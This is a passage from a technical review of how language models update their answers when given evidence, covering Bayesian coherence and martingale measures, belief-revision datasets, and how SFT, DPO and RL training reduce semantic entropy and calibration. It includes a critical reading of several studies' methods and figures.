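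| Likelihood ratio for Sydney | Canberra should end at | Log-odds shift due (nats) | Entropy afterwards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant text) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.617 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.693 |
| 81 | 0.10 | 4.39 | 0.325 |

A model that drops to 0.50 after 4-to-1 evidence has shifted about 1.6 times as far as it should. One that drops only to 0.69 after 81-to-1 evidence has shifted less than a third as far as it should. Any consistent shift after irrelevant text is an error.

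The switch point is the strength of evidence that leaves the two answers equally probable. For an ideal reasoner who starts with a probability of 0.9 on one answer, it is a likelihood ratio of 9, and for one who starts at 0.99, it is 99. As the evidence gets stronger, even an ideal reasoner's entropy rises, peaks at the switch point and then falls back to its starting level.

### Where a likelihood ratio comes from

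The simplest source of a likelihood ratio is a stated error rate. On a question with two possible answers, an adviser who is right 80% of the time names Sydney with probability 0.8 if Sydney is the capital and 0.2 if Canberra is, which gives a ratio of 4. An adviser who is right 90% of the time gives a ratio of 9. Two such advisers who agree give a ratio of 81 if their mistakes are independent. If the second copied the first, the ratio is still 9.

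If one urn holds 80% red balls and another 20%, drawing a red ball favours the first urn by 4 to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this urn problem, called ProteinWorld. Software invents a set of protein classes, their attributes and the laboratory tests that measure them, and links them with random probabilities. No model can have memorised the answers, and the researcher can calculate the correct posterior after every test result.

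A source's track record can also supply a likelihood ratio. A researcher could count how often a search engine's top passage names the right answer on questions with known answers. But this is an average, and a particular question may be unusual. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so sources that get this question wrong will mostly name Sydney. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time. If all its errors name Sydney, it names Sydney 20% of the time when the answer is Canberra, and the ratio is 80/20, or 4. If its errors are spread evenly over four cities, including Sydney, that 20% falls to 5%, and the ratio is 16.

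Researchers can rank ordinary passages as weaker or stronger evidence, but they can rarely calculate how far a passage should have moved the model. Nobody knows, for example, how often a paragraph placing Australia's federal parliament in Sydney would turn up in a prompt if Canberra were the capital. That depends on who wrote the paragraph, why, and how it reached the model. In many experiments the researcher writes a false passage for every question, so a passage that names Sydney is proof that the capital is somewhere else. But the model has no access to the experiment's design, and we wouldn't want it to treat documents as proof against their own claims.

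### Advice with a stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used stated error rates to compare models with an ideal observer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then gave the answer of a fictional adviser, described as another language model, and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt also either showed or hid Gemma's first answer. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence using the probabilities of the two answer tokens, rescaled to match how often Gemma was right.

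When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, and supporting advice by 1.095 times as much. If those average ratios held in the Canberra example, an 80% accurate adviser who named Sydney would lower the model's confidence in Canberra from 0.9 to 0.36, while Bayes' rule would lower it only to 0.69. If the same adviser named Canberra, the model's confidence would rise to 0.98, while Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.97.

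The switch points are more striking. With two options, an ideal observer changes its answer when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Gemma changed its answer at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
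| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question is guessing, and the prompt stated explicitly that 50% was chance. To end up undecided after starting with 0.77 confidence in its own answer, Gemma must have treated the guess as evidence favouring the other option by about 3.3 to 1. It treated the 70% adviser's answer as evidence of about 24 to 1.

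Showing the model its first answer had the opposite effect. Given opposing advice, Gemma switched answers 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Even without advice, seeing its first answer raised its confidence to an average of 0.21 above the ideal. When the prompt contained both the answer and opposing advice, the two errors largely cancelled, and confidence was only 0.086 too high. Testing only that condition might have made the model look close to Bayesian.

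*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open models were also up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. An experiment on updating should therefore put the evidence in a fresh prompt, without the model's earlier answer. This matters even more when the experiment includes a base model, which has not learned to treat part of a conversation as its own.

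Kumaran and colleagues also found both effects in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. All of these models had been through assistant training, so the experiment can't show whether that training caused the overreaction. The rescaling divided Gemma 3 12B's log-odds by 3.3, so a confidence of 0.77 corresponds to a raw answer probability of about 0.98. How far the model should have moved therefore depends on whether a researcher uses the raw answer distribution as the prior or calibrates it first.

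### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

When nobody can supply a likelihood ratio from outside, the model's own probabilities can provide one. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculated two quantities for each piece of evidence x and pair of answers:

expected shift = ln P(x | answer 1) − ln P(x | answer 2)

observed shift = log-odds of answer 1 with x − log-odds without x.

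The expected shift between two answers is the difference in the log-probability the model assigns to the evidence as a continuation, depending on which answer the prompt states as true. If a passage has a log-probability of −60 after a statement that the capital is Sydney and −62 after a statement that it is Canberra, the expected shift is 2 nats towards Sydney. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed shifts.

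GPT-4o wrote the test material for ten categories, each with at least five competing answers, twenty pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. This gave 6,460 comparisons per model. All the models were base models, and the table gives a smaller and a larger one from each family. The gradient is the slope of the line relating observed to expected shifts, and a perfect Bayesian would have a gradient of 1.

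| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
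| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of model size. But the gradient is more useful for judging how far models move, because the BCC is a correlation and ignores scale. A model that always shifted by a tenth of the right amount would have a perfect BCC of 1. Every model had a gradient below 1, and those in the table moved by less than half a nat for each nat implied by their own likelihoods.

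Part of this shortfall may come from the method. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its content, and random error in the expected shifts will flatten the line. Imran and colleagues found that the gradient was lower where the evidence was less probable as text, and they suspect the two are connected. A passage that names one of the answers would add another problem, because a model tends to assign a higher probability to a name that has just appeared in its input. The contrary passage about Sydney would therefore be a poor choice for this test.

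This result is hard to compare with Kumaran's because the BCC study judges updates against a likelihood computed from the model's own text probabilities, while Kumaran's uses an adviser's stated accuracy. The BCC study also tested no model after preference tuning, so the two results together don't establish that base models update too little and assistants too much. Laubrock's experiment with stated shares of AI-written texts did show roughly that pattern within the same model families. Running the BCC study on base and tuned versions of the same model would be a natural next step.

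Results from a single passage may also not carry over to long exchanges. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same coefficient to models playing games with incomplete information. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did, but this agreement weakened as the games went on.

### The Martingale Score

A Bayesian may expect new evidence to change its probabilities, but it can't expect them to change in a particular direction on average. Suppose a model at 0.9 for Canberra is about to hear from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The adviser will name Canberra with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the model should then move to 0.973. The adviser will name Sydney with a probability of 0.26, and the model should then move to 0.692. The average of the two outcomes is

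0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.90,

which is where the model started. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test by fitting a line across many questions:

belief after − belief before = M × belief before + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means that the higher a belief starts, the more it tends to rise, regardless of new evidence. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

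Six models answered three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves, and GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. At 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.9 rises by about 0.05 more per step on average than one that starts at 0.4.

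On forecasts, where the outcomes were known, scores further from zero went with less accurate probabilities. This counts against the possibility that positive scores arise because the model's first guesses are too cautious and sound reasoning moves them further in the direction they already lean.

The study examined how models' beliefs change as they reason, not how they respond to outside evidence. Applying the score to contrary passages alone can mislead, because the martingale property averages over all the evidence the model might have received. An experiment that shows only contrary evidence leaves out the cases in which the adviser would have agreed, so the average movement is no longer zero even for a perfect reasoner.

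The error can be large. Suppose a perfect Bayesian starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 for its original answers to three questions, then sees 4-to-1 evidence against each. Its probabilities should fall by 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03. The surest belief falls least, so the fitted slope is +0.67, more than twice the highest score in He and colleagues' results, and the reasoner would look badly entrenched. The sign changes if the researcher instead records belief in a fixed statement, which the model favours on some questions and rejects on others. Contrary evidence of the same strength would lower a belief of 0.9 by 0.21 and raise a belief of 0.1 by 0.21. The slope between those two points is −0.52, which would make the same reasoner look badly unstable.

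Adding supporting passages solves the problem only if supporting and contrary passages appear as often as the model's starting probabilities imply. In the Canberra example, 74% of passages should support Canberra and 26% Sydney. A fifty-fifty split would still lower the model's average belief in Canberra. The starting probabilities also have to be accurate. If the model assigns its answers a probability of 0.9 but is right on only 60% of the questions, real advisers will contradict it more often than those probabilities imply, and correct updating would lower its average belief from 0.90 to 0.85. In an experiment built around contrary evidence, it is safer to compare each shift with the likelihood ratio of the passage that produced it.

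### When the model should stay where it is

Some tests avoid probabilities and use items on which the model should clearly either revise its answer or keep it. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of this kind, called Belief-R. The model first reads two premises, for example that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads a third premise. When the third premise is that she will study late if the library stays open, the model should change its answer to "she may or may not". When it is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, the model should keep its conclusion, because this is just another possible reason to study late.

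The main score is the average of two accuracies, one on the 1,074 items that call for a revision and one on the 670 that don't. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, the strongest from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, and none scored much above 50%. A model that kept every correct conclusion and never revised one would also score 50%. Most of the smaller open models that could handle the first step almost never revised. Among the models that did revise, those that did better when a revision was due tended to do worse when it wasn't. This trade-off is the best reason to include both kinds of item, because if every item had called for a revision, the model that revised most readily would have ranked highest.

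Belief-R's scoring is open to dispute. Its correct answers reflect how most people interpret the sentences, and the dataset keeps only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed. But the question is what "necessarily" follows, and under strict logic the premise about the library staying open doesn't cancel the conclusion, because the essay alone still implies that the student will study late. A model that answers this way gets no credit, so some of the apparent failure to update may come from reading the premises literally.

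*DeltaLogic* (2026) separates the two errors more explicitly and counts only cases that the model got right at first. Its inertia rate is the share of answers that stay the same when they should change, and its over-flip rate is the share that change when they should stay the same. Qwen3-4B had an inertia rate of 0.60 and an over-flip rate of zero, while Phi-4-mini had rates of 0.20 and 0.10. These figures come from only 20 items per model, so they are rough. Every Qwen3-0.6B answer after the edit was "uncertain", which also produced an over-flip rate of zero. Like the context-following rate, these measures should be reported with a count of abstentions.

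Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, removed the ambiguity by using puzzles that a program can solve exactly. In one, the model has to work out which rules fit a series of number triples labelled yes or no. In the other, it has to work out which faults fit the readings from an electrical circuit. After each turn it lists every hypothesis that is still possible. Xu and colleagues distinguish three failures:

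- **Failed Stay:** new evidence is redundant, so the correct list does not change, but the model gives a wrong list.
- **Failed Update:** a correction replaces an earlier piece of evidence and changes the correct list, but the model does not give the new one.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model gives the right list from the evidence alone, but a wrong one when the prompt also contains irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority.

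| Failure rate | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | Qwen3.5-9B, rules | Qwen3.5-9B, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | 99.0% | 99.0% | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Failed Update | 98.0% | 98.0% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Failed Isolation | 97.0% | 97.0% | 83.7% | 95.4% |

These rates are higher than the failure rate on a single attempt, because each model attempted every item three times and one failure counted as a failure on the item. If the attempts were independent, a 60% rate would correspond to failing about 26% of the time on any one attempt. A model can also score a Failed Stay without having had the right list beforehand, so Qwen2.5-7B's 99% may mean that it could hardly do the puzzles at all. Qwen3.5-9B's results are more informative, because it failed often both when it should have moved and when it should have stayed. Telling the model in the prompt to track the evidence carefully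 gave mixed results, while reinforcement learning on the puzzles cut all three rates.

*Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (2026) points out that in many sycophancy benchmarks the user's challenge is always wrong. The model should therefore keep its position on every item in these tests.

### Whether a model has to be Bayesian

One could object to comparing a model with Bayes' rule at all, because training teaches it to predict text and then to give replies that people or programs score highly. Neither goal requires its answer distribution to follow the rule. An assistant that is 69% sure of Canberra should arguably answer Canberra every time, because naming Sydney in 31% of its replies would make it wrong more often. Its answers would then show no update after evidence worth 4 to 1, even if it had weighed the evidence perfectly.

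*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) raises a related difficulty about models that change their answers when challenged. To show that a model broke Bayes' rule, a researcher has to know what else the model believed, what it learned from the challenge, and whether its replies express its beliefs. The experiments don't establish any of this independently. For example, a model asked "Are you sure?" might learn only that the user asked a question, or it might take the question as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

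The usual reply is that probabilities must be consistent with each other to be useful, and a researcher can test whether they are without knowing the truth. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, someone can sell it a bet on each at those prices. The model pays 1.10 and gets back 1 whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and Filbry and colleagues used such bets to look for contradictions in models' forecasts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used debates that only one side could win. If both debaters privately give themselves a high chance of winning, at least one is overconfident, and researchers can tell this without deciding which. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that a model's ability to solve the task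 can't be mistaken for consistency.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Drift to Coherence* because a true likelihood may not be well defined for ordinary questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text. The model's earlier answers gave it no new information about the world, so its average probabilities should have stayed constant, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This drift is also a practical reason to sample each reply from a separate copy of the prompt when estimating an answer distribution.

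However, a model can be coherent and still update too little. If it assigned every document a likelihood ratio of 1, its probabilities would be consistent, but it would never learn anything from the documents. Coherence tests can reveal conflicts among a model's probabilities, but showing that it gives evidence too little weight requires a likelihood ratio obtained independently of the model.

It is also no longer plausible that language models can't do the calculation. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but recent reasoning models computed the externally defined posteriors exactly and remained consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. However, the models were given the probabilities in these tests. A model could pass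 them and still give too much weight to a passage about Sydney, because the passage comes with no probabilities.

When a model is compared before and after preference tuning, ordinary passages can show which version moved further, but not which came closer to moving the right amount. Items that state the source's accuracy can show both. For example, the prompt might state that a source names Sydney as Australia's capital, that Canberra and Sydney are the only options, and that the source is right on 80% of questions like this one. Repeating the item with accuracies from 50% to 99% would show how accurate the source must be before the model switches its answer.

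The switch point is useful because it does not depend on how decisively the model answers. Suppose training triples all of a model's log-odds, so that 9 to 1 for Canberra becomes 729 to 1. Evidence worth 9 to 1 against Canberra now shifts the log-odds by 6.59 nats instead of 2.20, and a researcher who treated the new answer probabilities as the model's beliefs would call that a gross overreaction. But the model still switches answers when the evidence against Canberra reaches 9 to 1, as it did before training.

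## What preference tuning does to semantic entropy

Preference tuning usually lowers semantic entropy by making a model's answers more decisive. We don't know exactly how large the drop is, or how much of it comes from preference tuning rather than the supervised fine-tuning before it. Training can also make answers more decisive without changing how much evidence it takes to switch them.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) reported an early version of the result. As summarised in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), it found that RLHF makes a model's replies more alike, both to the same prompt and across different prompts. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) followed the open model OLMo-2-7B through SFT, DPO and outcome-reward RL. In preregistered tests on two sets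 of prompts, variety fell at every stage. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", labelled each story by meaning and computed the entropy of the labels. Instruct models had much lower entropy than base models, and among instruct models entropy mostly fell as model size increased. Because a story has no right answer, these drops don't show what happens to entropy on factual questions.

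### Single-cluster collapse

Liu measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. One example is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Liu sampled ten replies to each of the first 200 questions, at a temperature of 1 and with up to 40 tokens per reply.

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of clusters | Mean semantic entropy (nats) |
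|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 2.158 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 5.5% | 7.27 | not given |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 | not given |

Qwen's instruct model gave ten replies that all fell into one cluster on 57 questions, and its base model did so on 2. Liu calls this collapse an "alignment tax", because semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones when it is zero for both. The frequency of collapse varies a great deal between models. Mistral's instruct model collapsed no more often than Qwen's base model.

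The base model's mean entropy is suspiciously high. It is 2.158 nats, and the maximum for ten replies is 2.303, so nearly every reply to nearly every question formed its own cluster. Some of that variety probably comes from the clustering. Liu's main method merges two replies if they share at least 40% of all the pairs of adjacent characters that appear in either, rather than testing for entailment.

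This rule can separate answers that agree and merge answers that differ. If we ignore capitals and count spaces, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share 7 of 20 character pairs, or 35%, so the rule separates them. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" share 26 of 38, or 68%, so it merges them. An instruct model that always answers in the same style of sentence would therefore seem to collapse even if its answers varied, and a base model that varies its format would seem diverse even if its answers all meant the same thing.

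Other clustering methods give very different rates. On the same 200 questions, entailment models put all of the Qwen instruct model's replies in one cluster only 6% to 9% of the time. Liu argues that these models split answers that agree. That is plausible for long replies, but there is no entailment figure for the base model to compare with. On all 790 questions in TruthfulQA, character overlap gives a rate of 40% and clustering by sentence vectors gives 79%. Liu also ran two vector encoders on Mistral's replies to the same 50 questions. The replies collapsed into one cluster on 78% of the questions with one encoder and 92% with the other, but the correlation between the encoders' cluster counts was only 0.033. Liu takes the two high rates as independent confirmation, but if both encoders were measuring meaning, they ought to agree better about which questions got varied answers.

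The paper contradicts itself on the effect of the threshold. In the main text, the character-overlap rate rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. That can't be right, because a stricter threshold can split clusters but never merge them. In the appendix, the rate falls from 59% at a threshold of 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6.

### Short answers, compressed models and replies that don't answer

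Answer length changes the result about as much as training does. Liu repeated the test on 50 questions with the Qwen instruct model and three limits on length:

| Maximum tokens | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of clusters | Mean semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | 3.02 | 0.676 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.46 | 1.769 |
| 200 | 8% | 8.30 | 1.929 |

With 200 tokens, the instruct model's entropy is close to the base model's with 40. Longer replies share fewer character pairs even when they agree, so this rise doesn't mean that the model became less certain. The gap of 27.5 percentage points is therefore specific to short replies and one way of comparing them.

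The abstract gives a different impression by reporting that a rate of 33.5% persists at 200 tokens, against 0% for the base model. The 33.5% comes from Mistral-7B with sentence vectors, but the base model's rate of about zero appears among the results for character overlap. The like-for-like figure for Qwen is the 8% in the table, or four questions.

Liu ran every model in the main comparisons with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Compression can't by itself explain the gap between Qwen's two versions, since both were compressed, but it may affect the size of the gap. In a check on 30 questions with a threshold of 0.6, Mistral's instruct model had a single-cluster rate of 63.3% at 4 bits and 26.7% at 8 bits. With a threshold of 0.7, the rate was 6.7% at both 4 and 8 bits, which Liu takes as evidence that compression makes no difference. The 63.3% is also hard to reconcile with Mistral's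 1.0% in the main comparison, where the looser threshold should have produced a higher rate.

A base model may also continue the text without answering the question, and each such continuation would count as another meaning. Liu looked through the base model's replies and judged them factually meaningful, but doesn't report how many didn't answer the question. The direction of the Qwen result is still credible despite these problems, but 28.5% is a poor estimate of how often the model gives one meaning every time.

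### Which stage narrows the answers

Qwen's developers haven't released an SFT-only version of Qwen3-14B, so the comparison above can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Liu therefore used two model families with public checkpoints. Zephyr is a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT and then DPO. Tulu 3 starts from Llama-3.1-8B and adds outcome-reward RL after DPO. For the Zephyr family, Liu also measured token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the tokens of one reply.

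| Stage | Single-cluster rate | Mean semantic entropy (nats) | Mean token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 2.170 | 1.175 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 2.024 | 1.055 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 1.897 | 0.776 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 2.209 | not given |
| After SFT | 0.0% | 2.123 | not given |
| After DPO and outcome-reward RL (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 2.174 | not given |

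Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse, because 3 of 200 questions had collapsed after SFT and 8 after DPO. Even if those three were all among the eight, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. Mean semantic entropy, which uses all 200 questions, doesn't follow the same pattern. In the Zephyr chain it fell by 0.146 nats during SFT and by another 0.127 during DPO. In the Tulu chain it fell by 0.086 during SFT, then rose by 0.051 during DPO.

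Zephyr kept 66% of the base model's token entropy and 87% of its semantic entropy, figures that don't support Liu's explanation either. If DPO reduced variety between replies while leaving most of the uncertainty about individual tokens, as Liu suggests, semantic entropy should have fallen more than token entropy. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because the base model's semantic entropy was already near the maximum for ten samples, so the real fall may be larger than the measured one.

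Karouzos and colleagues provide better evidence on this question. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, sampling 16 replies per prompt. Their main measure is the average distance between sentence vectors, which requires no clusters or threshold. The table shows how much the variety of replies changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

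| Line of training | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (outcome-reward RL only) | | | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both of the longer lines. In SFT, the Think models learned from reasoning written by only two other models, which reduced the variety of their own output. The Instruct line continued from the Think model's SFT checkpoint with replies from more sources and recovered some of the lost variety, but DPO then reduced it again. DPO's effect therefore depends partly on how much variety remains after SFT.

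These figures are also limited because Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p filter of 0.95, which gave less likely answers little chance to appear, and because sentence vectors reflect style as well as the answer. Even so, SFT probably accounts for much of the drop in entropy from a base model to an instruct model, so attributing the whole drop to preference tuning would overstate its effect.

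### Why rewards concentrate probability

Idealised RLHF adds a multiple of the reward gap between two replies to their log-odds. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Canberra odds of 9 to 1 over Sydney, and judges prefer Canberra by enough to add 3 nats to the log-odds. The odds become 181 to 1, and semantic entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.034 nats. The chance that ten samples all agree rises from 35% to 95%.

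This is sharpening, which gives likely answers more probability without changing which answer is favoured. It happens when judges prefer what the model already tends to say. If they had preferred Sydney by 2.2 nats, the model would have ended at an even split, with more entropy than before. Only a stronger preference would have concentrated its answers again, this time on Sydney. The formula leaves the odds between two replies unchanged if they get the same reward.

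Training on text works differently. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a model trained only to predict text should end up with probabilities that match how often it is right. Pre-training and SFT both use cross-entropy loss, which charges the model −ln p when it gave probability p to the text that actually came next. Take a group of questions with two possible answers each, on which the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

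−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673. This adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer, so a well-trained base model should have learned it.

A reward for being right has no such effect. If the model gives its favourite answer with probability p, its average reward on the same questions is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. That rises from 0.54 at p = 0.7 to 0.60 at p = 1. The reward is highest when the model always gives its favourite, which produces zero semantic entropy on questions it gets wrong 40% of the time. Human preferences create the same incentive if judges prefer right answers on average. The penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

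Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, suggests that the updates themselves are a further cause. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model has sampled, and the model samples its most probable replies most often. One part of each update also raises the probability of the rewarded tokens in other contexts, by an amount that depends on how similar the model's internal representations of those contexts are. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was quite high, at 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Rewarding a reply to one prompt can therefore make the model more confident on others. The derivation assumes that no two representations point in opposing directions, and another part of the update, which can distinguish between contexts better, may counteract the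 effect.

### Right more often, or just as sure when wrong

Lower entropy is harmless if the model has become right more often. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model got 56% of problems right with one attempt and the final Think model got 93%. Yet nearly every version, including the base model, found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94% to 97% of problems. Taking the most common of the 16 answers improved the base model's score by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. Training had mostly moved probability to the answer the base model already gave most often, so little of value was lost.

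When a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, its confidence doesn't help tell them apart. For example, a base model might give its most likely answer a probability of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.60 on hard ones, and be right that often on each. If preference tuning then adds 3 nats to the log-odds of every such answer without correcting any of them, the probabilities become 0.997 and 0.968.

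| | Probability of favourite | Actually right | Chance that ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, before | 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| Hard questions, before | 0.60 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Easy questions, after | 0.997 | 95% | 97% |
| Hard questions, after | 0.968 | 60% | 72% |

The tuned model is still less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, so someone with its exact probabilities could rescale them to recover the original confidence. But entropy estimated from ten samples would be zero for most questions of both kinds.

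Nakkiran and colleagues tested for this kind of loss directly. They put five worked examples in each prompt, which also helps get a base model to answer the question, then sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Across more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, nearly all base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruct models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

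They also compared the stages of a Zephyr chain built on Mistral-7B, the same base model that Liu used. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This is stronger evidence against DPO than Liu's count of collapsed questions because it takes accuracy into account. It also eases the worry that the variety in base models' outputs is mainly noise from failing to answer, since noise wouldn't match their error rates so closely.

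Base models are not always well calibrated. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even though many replies disagreed with it. Sharpening would improve calibration in that case. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect different results on TruthfulQA than on their four datasets, because TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions found in the training text. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, taking the most common answer worsened every model's score on TruthfulQA, including the base model's. Even an untuned model may therefore repeat the same error with confidence on TruthfulQA, the dataset Liu used.

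Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate how much of the loss of variety came from removing wrong replies and how much from real narrowing among right ones. Narrowing accounted for under 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, 38% on another, 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. For a question like the capital of Australia, all the right replies belong to one semantic cluster, so narrowing among them doesn't change semantic entropy. The split therefore misses what matters for such a question, which is whether the replies vary when the model is wrong.

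### When token entropy and semantic entropy disagree

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that token entropy collapsed while what they call semantic entropy stayed high during outcome-reward RL on MiMo-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. They computed semantic entropy over recurring phrases rather than answers. They collected phrases of three to five words that recur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", grouped the ones with similar meanings, and computed the entropy of how often they appeared.

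Most tokens in a solution belong to routine steps such as arithmetic. Average token entropy fell as the model's predictions for these steps became more certain, but the model still used a wide range of strategies. A model could use ten different strategies on a problem and reach the same answer each time. Its entropy over strategies would be high and its entropy over answers zero, so the result is consistent with the narrowing of answers described above.

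Liu cites a study that found the opposite combination, in which outcome-reward RL raised token entropy while final answers became less varied. Token entropy therefore can't substitute for semantic entropy when comparing a model before and after training, and what a paper reports as "semantic entropy" during RL may be a different measure.

### Training that rewards calibration over meanings

If rewards cause the loss of information, a different reward might prevent it. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) start from a weakness of the usual correctness reward. It gives every wrong reply zero, whether the model's wrong replies all agree or all differ, so it doesn't discourage the model from settling on one wrong answer.

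They add a second reward to the one for correctness, based on the other replies to the same question. For a correct reply, it is the share of the other replies that agree, and for a wrong reply, it is the share that disagree. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia eight times and answers Canberra twice and Sydney six times. Each Sydney reply disagrees with two of the other seven, so it gets 0.29. If the six wrong replies had named six different cities, each would have gotten 1. The correctness reward is still needed because a model can score well on the second reward by giving many different wrong answers. With the second reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3% after 2,000 training examples.

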